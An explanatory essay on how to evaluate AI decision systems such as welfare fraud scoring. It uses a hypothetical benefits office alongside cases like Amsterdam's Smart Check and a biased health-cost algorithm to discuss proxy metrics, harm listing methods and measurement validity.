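# Measuring what an AI decision system does, and showing which metrics it responds to

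## What a decision system is judged on, what is measured and what it optimises

An AI decision system is software that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score, rank or select new cases, so that an organisation can decide whom to treat, hire, lend to or investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys such systems in courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices. It notes that more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores in pre-trial decisions. The people responsible for such a system care about many things it may affect, but they measure only some of them, and engineers tune the system to improve fewer still, often just one. Anyone who wants to know what the system does has to distinguish these three groups and then find out which of the measured quantities it responds to.

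Welfare agencies are buying these systems. US states face financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, and they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

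### One application, from form to consequence

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a city office's system scores 1,000 benefit applications a month and sends 100 of them for extra checks.

One applicant is an office cleaner whose hours change every week. Her form and documents give the benefits office her income, address, household and past claims. Software turns these into inputs, the quantities the model uses in its calculation, and the model returns a score of 0.31, meaning an estimated 31% chance that a check would find an error. The office has enough staff for 100 checks a month, so it checks the 100 applications with the highest scores. This month the hundredth score is 0.15, which becomes the threshold. A caseworker asks the applicant for three months of bank statements and holds her payment until they arrive. The statements show one unusual deposit, a tax refund, and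 the application is correct. Her first payment comes five weeks late, and she borrows money for the rent in the meantime. The office's database records only that the application was checked and no error was found.

Amsterdam built a very similar system, called Smart Check. It used 15 inputs to score welfare applications and sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by journalists who obtained the city's code and documents. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

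To train the model, the office collects past applications that caseworkers checked and gives each a label *y*, which is 1 if the check found an error and 0 if it did not. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its scores *p* fit the labels, typically by maximising the sum of *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) over all past cases. That sum rises when applications with errors get high scores and correct ones get low scores. The office sets the threshold separately, based on its staff numbers or the harm of each kind of mistake, and the threshold can be badly matched to the scores. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", while the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work, and Lighthouse Reports suspect that the threshold was too low for real applicants.

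Some systems keep learning from feedback while in use. Such a system follows a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. If the benefits office set the reward at one point per euro recovered, the policy would shift towards applications with large recoverable sums. The 900 applications that nobody checks would produce no reward, so the system would learn nothing from them.

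### Three lists

The first list contains the considerations, which are all the things people should judge the system on, whether or not anyone can measure them. They include the cleaner's rent, correct payments and equal treatment.

The second holds the metrics. A metric is a number that stands for a consideration, with a stated way of obtaining it. Many metrics are proxies for something harder to measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case in which researchers used a model to look for signs of a coming stroke in medical records, and found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records held billing codes, which depend on who goes to a doctor and gets tested, so the model had largely picked out heavy users of health care. The benefits office's label has the same weakness. It stands for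 whether an application was correct, but it records what a caseworker found in applications that somebody chose to check.

The third list contains only the metrics in the objective, the function that engineers train or tune the system to maximise. Engineers often write the objective as a loss to minimise, which is the same function with its sign reversed. If the objective combines several metrics, each is multiplied by a weight. In the objective "errors found minus 0.2 × honest applicants delayed", delaying five honest applicants cancels out finding one error. With 30 errors found and 70 honest applicants delayed, the objective equals 30 − 14 = 16.

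In the constructed office, the city council would name at least six considerations for judging the system. The monthly dashboard reports four numbers: errors found, money recovered, average days to a decision and caseworkers' hours. The system optimises only the fit between its scores and past labels.

Amsterdam also measured fewer things than it aimed for with Smart Check, and the model optimised fewer still. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the city's aims: to keep residents out of debt, to spare entitled people an unpleasant investigation, to treat groups equally and to keep welfare affordable. The city measured how often the model wrongly flagged people, and compared groups. The model learned to reproduce labels from past investigations. When tests showed that it wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others, the city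 changed how much each training case counted, which added one more consideration to the objective.

The number of considerations covered usually shrinks from what a system is judged on, to what is measured, to what it optimises, but the lists themselves don't always get shorter. An objective can contain terms that stand for no consideration, such as a penalty that keeps a model simple. A single consideration can also have several metrics. Amsterdam's first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch ones, which suggests the opposite. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that reporting every available metric does not remove the choice between them, because somebody still has to justify which ones count.

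A metric outside the objective can still constrain the decision to use a system. A guardrail metric is one that nobody is trying to improve but that must not worsen beyond a set limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrail metrics when it tests changes to its app. In the paper's example, a change should increase the minutes of music played, and the minutes of podcasts played are the guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts. The benefits office might require that the average wait of honest applicants rise by no more than two days.

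What happened to the cleaner is a side effect, which is a change that the system causes in a consideration its objective does not include. Side effects can be good or bad. Identifying any effect requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system or with the earlier procedure. If caseworkers would have picked her application anyway, the model did not cause the late rent.

### Why accuracy does not show that a system helps

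Liu and colleagues observe that most of these systems rest on models that developers benchmark for predictive accuracy, and that nothing ensures that they lead to good outcomes once in use. The benefits office shows why accuracy can be a poor measure. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 applications contain an error and that the 100 checks find 30 of them (these figures are also invented). The system has classified 30 faulty and 880 error-free applications correctly, an accuracy of 91%. A system that flagged no applications would be 95% accurate but would find none of the errors.

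Better metrics exist for rare events, but they also leave out the baseline. Suppose the system finds 30 errors in 100 checks. If caseworkers choosing by hand used to find 24, the system has found six more errors and spared six honest people a check. If they used to find 32, it has made things worse, even though its accuracy is the same.

A system's effect also depends on what people do with its scores. Liu and colleagues cite a large trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers, which the caseworkers largely ignored. They also distinguish two ways of choosing whom to act on. An office can select the people with the worst expected outcome if it does nothing, E[Y(0) | X], or the people for whom acting is expected to make the most difference, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Here X is what the office knows about a person, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with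 and without the intervention. An accurate risk model serves only the first rule. For example, it can identify the application most likely to contain an error, but correcting that error may be worth only €4 a month.

The gap between the two rules can cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have short predicted survival, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. These patients now die sooner, but the model would look successful to anyone monitoring its predictions because it separates long from short survivors as well as it did before, or better.

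Greater accuracy can also widen gaps between groups when there are few places to hand out. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) models two groups whose true risk differs on average by Δ, with scores that track true risk with fidelity ρ, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (exact). If *D* is the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection, then for high thresholds *t* the logarithm of *D* grows roughly as *t* × ρ × Δ. Suppose the constructed office has two groups of 500 applicants, with average risks half a standard deviation apart. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a fidelity of 0.4 splits the 100 checks about 59 to 41, and a fidelity of 0.8 splits them about 67 to 33. Whether the wider split is unfair depends on where the difference in risk comes from and how a check affects the person, and accuracy measures neither. The evidence from real data is weaker than the theory, because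 Moon and colleagues added random noise to existing risk scores from Toronto child welfare and US cancer records and did not compare deployed models of differing accuracy.

Field results are mixed. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) draws on nearly a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. Liu and colleagues summarise the system's effect on pupils as weak or null. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points.

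Amsterdam ran a live pilot in 2023, and accounts of it conflict. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to beat the old method and cut false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, hardly changed the likelihood of finding an application that deserved one, and introduced new bias in the opposite direction. It also points out that the model fully replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so the city had no concurrent baseline, which may be why the dispute is so hard to settle. The city shelved the system that November.

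### Four questions in place of one

A councillor who hears about the cleaner may ask whether the system can "see" delay. That is four questions, and they can have four different answers:

1. Is the metric an input to the system?
2. Is it in the objective?
3. Can the system's actions change it?
4. Does the system in fact move it, compared with the baseline?

For delay in the constructed office, the first two answers are no, because the wait has not happened when the model computes its score and the labels do not record it. The third answer is yes, because every flag delays a payment. The fourth requires measurement, because the old procedure also delayed people. An applicant's age gives the reverse pattern if the office uses it as an input, because no decision about benefits will change it.

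Officials who list a system's inputs have not shown whether its results differ between groups. None of Smart Check's 15 inputs referred explicitly to gender, ethnic background or other characteristics that discrimination law protects, but its flagging rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants still differed by 18 percentage points. Inputs that correlate with nationality are enough to produce such a difference.

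A metric table has one row for each consideration, with cells for the answers to these questions. A cell stays empty until someone has evidence to put in it. The benefits office's table starts out like this.

| Consideration | Metric | Is it an input? | Is it in the objective? | Can the system's actions change it? | Does the system move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | | | | | |
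| Money recovered | | | | | |
| Delay for honest applicants | | | | | |
| Unequal rates of checking | | | | | |
| Eligible people who withdraw | | | | | |
| Caseworkers' time | | | | | |

Paying claimants correctly also means not paying them too little. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, put overpayments in 2024-25 at £9.5bn, or 3.3% of benefit spending. It also counted £1.2bn of underpayments through official error, and about £3.7bn that went unpaid because claimants had not reported a change in their circumstances. A system that learns only from overpayments misses both of these shortfalls.

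Money recovered needs its own row because pursuing it can make decisions less correct. The Dutch tax authority had to prove that its detection of childcare benefit fraud was efficient by seizing enough money to cover the costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) identifies this as a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right.

Delays affect people who did nothing wrong, and there may be many of them. According to IBTimes UK, the DWP says its Universal Credit reviews saved £1.7bn, while the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, reports that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

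In October 2026, an MP asked the DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This does not rule out a trial that selects claims for review. The reply included savings targets but no rates for any group, so it does not show whether some groups are checked more than others.

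Withdrawal is the easiest row to overlook, since a person who gives up may look in the database like someone who was never entitled. In Business Day's *Sassa fraud detection hits beneficiaries ‘unjustifiably’* (2026), researcher Kelle Howson attributes the vast majority of recent grant cancellations in South Africa to reviews that recipients did not complete, sometimes because they could not pay for transport or never received the notice. The article does not give the share of these recipients who were eligible.

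The limit of 100 checks is set by how much time caseworkers have. In Amsterdam's procedure, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated it and a third made the decision.

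## Listing what the system should be judged on

The benefits office's metric table has six rows so far, which came from following one cleaner's application and reading about similar systems. If the office stops there, it will probably miss some metrics. It can look for more by starting from the people affected, a general list of what makes life go well, a list of known harms, the instructions that pass through the system, or past failures.

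### Five ways to draw up the list

Stakeholder mapping starts with a description of the system and lists the people it could affect, with what each could gain or lose. Applicants and caseworkers deal with the system directly, but a late payment also affects an applicant's children and landlord, who never use it. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute to the Council of Europe, describes five steps. The project team identifies whom the system could affect, considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice, decides what it wants from consulting people, chooses a method, and then reviews its plans in light of what it has heard. Before these steps, the team does a short risk analysis so that riskier projects get wider consultation.

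An office can also start from an established set of indicators. The OECD's Better Life Index compares countries on topics such as housing, income and health, and the engineering standard IEEE 7010 covers the effects of autonomous systems on well-being. The office then has to narrow the set to what its system could change. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) shows one way to do this. It starts from the capabilities approach, a theory of human flourishing by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen that covers bodily health, freedom of affiliation and much else. The assessor picks the capabilities that fit the goals of the system's field, chooses metrics for them, and produces a scorecard. This selection can miss side effects, because they often lie outside those goals. For example, a benefits office that kept only the capabilities related to income would leave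 out privacy.

A harm taxonomy is a classified list of harms that other systems have caused or could cause. The user goes through it and asks of each type whether this system could do the same, and to whom. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, built one from 172 articles and frameworks. It has five main types:

- allocative harms, where people lose resources or opportunities
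- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups
- representational harms, where it portrays some groups as inferior
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment
- harms to society, such as deeper inequality

Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy draws attention to some issues and away from others. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so the review was almost certain to find those two.

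System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, or system states that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether a hazard arises if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it in force for too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action. The output is a list of these actions, each with its causes and the loss it could lead to.

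Incident records provide examples of harms that have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses, and AIAAIC documents incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, argue that users should ask which circumstances made an earlier failure possible and whether the new system shares them. In 2020, for example, a British algorithm gave 40% of students lower exam grades than they expected, and universities had to cope with admissions they had not planned for. A benefits office aware of this case might add a row for the courts and charities that deal with the office's mistakes.

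Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and the news rarely covers harms such as a late rent payment. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classified real incidents and found that earlier work had already defined most of the harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) instead built a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, and reports that it identifies detailed harms that earlier taxonomies overlooked. Both findings can be right, since a broad heading such as "loss of a service" covers many experiences that nobody has yet described.

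### Two methods applied to the benefits office

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) turns a stakeholder map into a grid, with a row for each kind of person and a column for each kind of mistake. Each cell holds a short story for someone to finish. In the hypothetical benefits office, one story might begin, "You are a landlord, and the system has flagged your tenant's correct application."

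When the system flags a correct application for a check, the applicant waits for her money, has to show a stranger her bank statements, and may give up. Her landlord gets the rent late. The caseworker wastes hours on the check, and more people ask a local charity for help with documents. Someone else hears about the checks and decides not to apply. If the system misses an error, an applicant may receive too much for a year and then have to repay it all at once.

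Suppose the office's hazard analysis lists two losses: an entitled person goes without money she needs, and the office pays someone the wrong amount. One hazard is a payment on hold when the rent is due. The office then examines the caseworker's order to hold a payment. The caseworker could hold the payment on a correct application or fail to hold it on a faulty one. The caseworker could also leave the hold in place after the documents arrive, or close an entitled applicant's case because documents are missing. A likely cause of long holds is that completed checks wait in the same queue as new ones. Nobody sees how long each hold lasts, because the office's database doesn't record it.

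| Consideration | Found with the stakeholder grid? | Found with the hazard analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | Yes | Yes |
| Money recovered | No | No |
| Delay for honest applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal rates of checking | No | No |
| Eligible people who withdraw | Yes | Yes |
| Caseworkers' time | Yes | Only as a cause of delay |
| Debts from errors found late | Yes | Only as a wrong payment |
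| Privacy of bank records | Yes | No |
| Costs to landlords and charities | Yes | No |
| Entitled people who never apply | Yes | No |
| Payments held after documents arrive | No | Yes |

Both methods are designed to find harms, so neither identified money recovered, which the office wants. They also missed unequal checking, because each cell and each instruction concerns one application, and inequality shows only in comparisons between groups. Buçinca and colleagues dealt with this by giving demographic groups their own rows. The hazard analysis would have revealed unequal checking if the office had listed unequal treatment as a loss. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy covers it directly.

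Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the grid, which covers the system's mistakes but can miss harm from its intended use. An applicant whom the system correctly flags for a €4 error on her form waits just as long as the cleaner. Another team would fill in the cells differently, so this one run does not show which method is better in general.

### Tools that suggest harms

Filling in a grid takes time, and several research groups have used language models for part of the work. Buçinca and colleagues gave unfinished stories from five scenarios, including hiring and loan applications, to 98 crowd workers and to GPT-3. They collected 4,113 answers, judged 93% of them meaningful and counted the different kinds of harm named for each stakeholder. In the hiring scenario, the average was 11.1 for the crowd workers, 10.9 for GPT-3 and 13.6 for the two combined. A combined list can't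 be shorter than either of its parts, and this one draws on about twice as many answers, so the result doesn't show that mixing people and models works better than collecting more answers from either one alone.

They also interviewed nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI. All nine pointed to plausible harms on the list that they thought they would have missed. One, for instance, had forgotten the stress on content moderators. But some worried that teams would copy the list without thinking, or have to sort through hundreds of suggestions.

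*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows developers reports of incidents related to what they are building, and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms that they can edit. Its 42 participants produced 895 different harms, some they wrote themselves and some they selected from the tool's suggestions. Raters then scored the likelihood and severity of each harm on a four-point scale, and sometimes disagreed. Three raters scored the likelihood of an email summariser leaking other users' data as 3, 1 and 2.

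Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, adapt the approach of *AHA!* to assessments of fundamental rights, and complain that the *AHA!* paper reveals little about how its tool works internally. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compares the harms named by a control group, by people who read stories, and by people who also discussed them. It sorts the harms into 17 types and measures their spread with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of harms in each type. The entropy was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with discussion, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types. A wider spread does not mean a better list, because a far-fetched harm of an unusual type raises the entropy as much as a likely one.

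Tang and colleagues built a model that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. Another language model, GPT-4o, chose its suggestions over those of a simple text search in 86% of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also provided the labels used to train the ranking model, so the result partly measures how consistent GPT-4o is with its own labels. However, one researcher's judgements matched GPT-4o's in 43 of 50 sampled cases. In a separate study, 21 people drew up plans for assessing risks, used the tool and then revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 scales, but the study had no control group and no outsider rated the plans.

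*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who volunteer for such studies may already care about the subject. The tools may therefore help an engineer less if they see no need for them.

None of these results shows how complete a list is. To find out, someone would have to keep a list made before launch, record the harms that occurred afterwards and calculate what share of them was on the list. Buçinca and colleagues report no such check. Tang and colleagues did test their model on products from the following twenty months, but GPT-4o again judged whether the suggested incidents were relevant, and nobody checked whether those products went on to cause harm. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) takes its reference list from news coverage, which is closer to real events, but the list mixes impacts that AI systems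 have caused with ones they could cause. The test would be difficult in any case, because an office that acts on its list prevents some of the harms on it, and these then look like false alarms.

### Impacts and harms

A complete list could still describe the wrong things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that the "impacts" in an assessment are proxies for harm that the people who run the assessment and the people who judge it agree on. For example, environmental assessors estimate how much a project will pollute a river, but they do not measure whether the people who live beside it fall ill.

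The impacts an assessment lists can differ greatly from the harms people suffer. In 2018, a consulting firm assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. One impact the firm listed was that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the firm's report did not mention the refugee crisis.

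Measuring delay in the benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale. A 35-day wait counts the same for the cleaner, who has to borrow her rent, as for an applicant with savings.

This is an argument for writing the list with the people affected, in their own terms. But if every office writes its own list, nobody can compare two systems. Jenkins and Nericcio describe a hospital buyer choosing between two products that detect eye disease but make different kinds of mistakes. The buyer needs the same measures for both. Shelby and colleagues add that people who use different names for similar harms have trouble working together. Metcalf and colleagues accept that shared categories help experts from different fields cooperate, but they don't think a regulator can settle the list by decree.

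The benefits office can use both kinds of row. It can share a fixed set with other benefits offices, compare itself with them on those rows only, and add local rows from its own applicants. But officials may come to treat the fixed set as the whole list.

### Who takes part, and when to stop

Metcalf and colleagues want regulators, companies, affected communities and independent investigators to take part, because none of them has enough knowledge or authority alone. They say the people who live with a system are often the best experts on its harms and should be paid for their help. Crowd workers are a poor substitute. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, only 15% of the crowd workers who answered the question said that an AI system had ever affected them badly. The benefits office should ask applicants it has checked and people who gave up, who will be harder to find because they no longer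 have an open case.

Shelby and colleagues stopped looking for sources when new ones added no themes, a point researchers call saturation. Saturation depends on who is asked, since thirty caseworkers may repeat each other without ever mentioning a landlord. Tang and colleagues first compared products and incidents on eight features. After 21 users tried the system, they added 13 more features, including the vulnerable groups affected and the safeguards already in place. A sensible rule for the office is to stop when a different method and a different group of people both produce nothing new, and to start again when the system changes or a complaint fits no row.

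Even then, nobody can prove that the list is complete. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress, because the only way to check whether an assessment found all the harms is to carry out another assessment. They think only a body with the authority to demand changes can decide when a list is good enough, and that the body needs broad agreement to do so.

The list also has to stay readable, so the office can merge two rows if every question in the metric table has the same answer for both. It should keep rows separate if the answers could differ, as with the wait for a caseworker and the wait for an applicant's documents, because hiring more caseworkers would shorten only the first.

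A row should stay in the table even if nobody can find a metric for it. Assessors are most likely to detect the effects they already have good tools to measure, and Metcalf and colleagues observe that the people who suffer most are the least likely to appear in the results. Most of the cells can be filled in without a metric. For example, the office can't count the entitled people who never apply because they have heard about the checks. But it knows that their number is not an input to the model or part of its objective, and that more checks could plausibly increase that number. The office only has to leave open whether the system has in fact increased it. If the office deleted the row, the council would not know that the question existed.

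## Turning a consideration into a metric

The benefits office has listed eleven considerations, but it cannot yet say how its system is doing on any of them. "Delay for honest applicants" leaves open which applicants count, when the delay starts and ends, and whether the dates in the database are right. (The office and all its figures remain invented.)

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a method for such problems from the social sciences. Social scientists call something a construct if they want to measure it but cannot observe it directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They treat each link between a construct and a number as an assumption they must state and test. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the number used to measure it.

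### From a word to a number

The office first has to define what it means by delay. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) suggests starting from the questions people already ask. In its example, a rail operator wants software to rank job applicants, and managers ask whether it will save staff time or create extra work. The evaluators turn these questions into a construct, productivity, and list observable signs of it. They also separate what they can learn by testing the model from what they can learn only by watching people use it.

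The cleaner might ask how long a check will keep her from money she is owed. The office can therefore define delay as the number of days a check postpones payment to someone entitled to it. The observable it chooses is the number of days between its normal payment date and the first payment, which no test of the model alone could provide.

The office must also state who the metric covers. Suppose that 60 checked applicants with correct forms get their money an average of 35 days late, and that ten more give up after 60 days without money. The average delay is 35 days if the office counts only the people it paid, and 38.6 days if it counts everyone. The first metric would also improve whenever someone gave up after a long wait.

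The time window can distort a metric too. If the office reports on March's applications in early April, it will have only the short delays, because the long ones have not ended. It could instead follow each month's applicants for 90 days. Jacobs and Wallach describe a time-window mistake that Human Rights Watch uncovered in Britain's Universal Credit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period whose start depended on when she had claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would receive too little benefit. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income stayed the same. A metric has test–retest reliability if it gives the same result when what it measures has not changed.

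### Random and systematic error

The office can write each recorded delay as

M = T + b(group) + e

Here M is the recorded delay, T is the true delay, and e is a random error that averages to zero, such as a typing slip. The term b(group) is a systematic error, or bias, that affects everyone in a group the same way.

Suppose paper forms lie in the post room for four days before a clerk registers them, while the system registers online forms at once. The recorded delay is then four days too short for paper applicants. If both groups really get their money 20 days late, the database shows 16 days for paper applicants and 20 for online ones. An office that wanted to help the slower group would favor online applicants, even though both groups' payments are equally late.

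More data would reduce the random error but not the four-day bias. If random errors have a standard deviation of 10 days, they typically shift the average of 100 cases by about 1 day and the average of 10,000 cases by about 0.1 days. To estimate the bias, the office needs a better source for a sample of cases, such as postmarks and bank statements for 50 applicants from each group. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of bias from dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more.

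Other metrics depend on judgement. Two caseworkers may disagree about whether a gift from an aunt counts as income. The office can ask both to assess the same 100 files and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. If each finds errors in 30 files, chance would produce agreement on 58. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (88 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 0.71. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a similar statistic when ratings of AI systems are used to decide on deployment or compliance. Caban also warns that raters can agree and still be wrong, as two caseworkers would be about the cleaner's file if both mistook tax refunds for income.

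When the office picks out cases with extreme scores, random error makes them look more extreme, on average, than they are. The reliability of a metric is the share of its variance that comes from true differences, var(T) / var(M). Suppose the office compares its teams of caseworkers on a delay metric with a reliability of 0.6 and no bias, and picks the teams whose recorded delays average 2 days above the mean. If true delays and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true delay of these teams is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 days above the mean. The other 0.8 days come from random error.

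Suppose the office sends these teams on a training course that has no effect. If their true delays stay the same and next month's errors are unrelated to this month's, their recorded delays will probably fall to about 1.2 days above the mean. The course will seem to have cut their delays by 0.8 days. The office can avoid this mistake by comparing them with equally slow teams left untrained, whose recorded delays should fall by about the same amount.

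### Testing validity

A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity and treat each as a matter of degree. The office can use four of them to test its delay metric.

Content validity is the extent to which a metric covers everything the construct includes. The date of the first payment does not capture the delay for an applicant who gets half her money on time and the other half two months later. The office could add the date of the final payment as a second metric.

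Convergent validity is the extent to which a metric agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. The office could ask 100 applicants when their money arrived and compare their answers with the database. Thomas and Uminsky cite English hospitals that faced emergency department waiting-time targets. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said that they had been. Patients may misremember, but some hospitals had also kept people waiting in queues of ambulances. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. Two reoffending risk scores will agree if both use arrests to stand for crimes, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

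To test discriminant validity, the office asks whether the metric also picks up something it isn't meant to measure. If payments to unchecked applicants are also delayed in August, the delay metric reflects staff holidays as well as checks. Subtracting the average delay for similar unchecked applicants would remove most of the holiday effect.

A metric has predictive validity if it is related to things that should go with the construct but are not part of the metric. For example, applicants with longer recorded delays should fall behind on their rent more often. If they don't, the dates may be wrong, or delay may do less harm than the office assumed. This tests the delay metric, which is separate from testing how well the model predicts errors in new applications.

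### Health costs as a measure of health needs

Choosing the wrong metric as a label can do harm on a large scale. US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients with complex illnesses for extra-care programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how much care they needed. The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and included the product's scores, its inputs and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those in the top 45%.

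Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions is itself a proxy, since it depends on who gets diagnosed, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy.

The software would have passed a test of how well it predicted its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients later had annual costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system reduce the care that Black patients receive. Cost therefore understates Black patients' need, and leaving race out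 of the inputs, as the developers did, does not remove that bias.

The study estimates in two ways how much difference a better measure would make. In a simulation, it replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance.

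The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their labels: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. In data kept out of training, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. This comparison is a better guide to what an organisation could achieve by changing the label alone. The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since the highest-risk 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

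Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. The benefits office shouldn't assume that its caseworkers will make up for a bad label.

In response to this case, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that developers draw a diagram of what causes what, including causes nobody has measured. In health care, both illness and access to treatment affect costs. In the benefits office, the label "error found" depends on whether the form contains an error and on how hard the caseworker looked. If caseworkers spend twice as long on the forms of people with irregular hours, they will find a larger share of that group's errors, and the model will overestimate the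 group's error rate.

### Why reporting every metric does not settle the choice

The health software was fair by one metric, because equal scores meant roughly equal costs, and unfair by another, because they did not mean equal health. The benefits office could publish every fairness metric it can calculate and let readers judge. Suppose it divides its 1,000 applications into two groups and gets these results:

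| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Applications with an error | 40 | 10 |
| Applications checked | 80 | 20 |
| Errors found | 24 | 6 |
| Correct applications checked | 56 of 460 | 14 of 490 |

In both groups, 30% of checks find an error, and the checks find 60% of all errors. The system treats the groups equally by those two metrics, but it checks 12.2% of the honest applicants in group A and only 2.9% of those in group B. If the groups have different error rates, an imperfect system cannot make all three metrics equal across them.

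Jacobs and Wallach describe the same conflict over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The company that made it replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, so more arithmetic could not have resolved the dispute. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it was about which kind of fairness matters.

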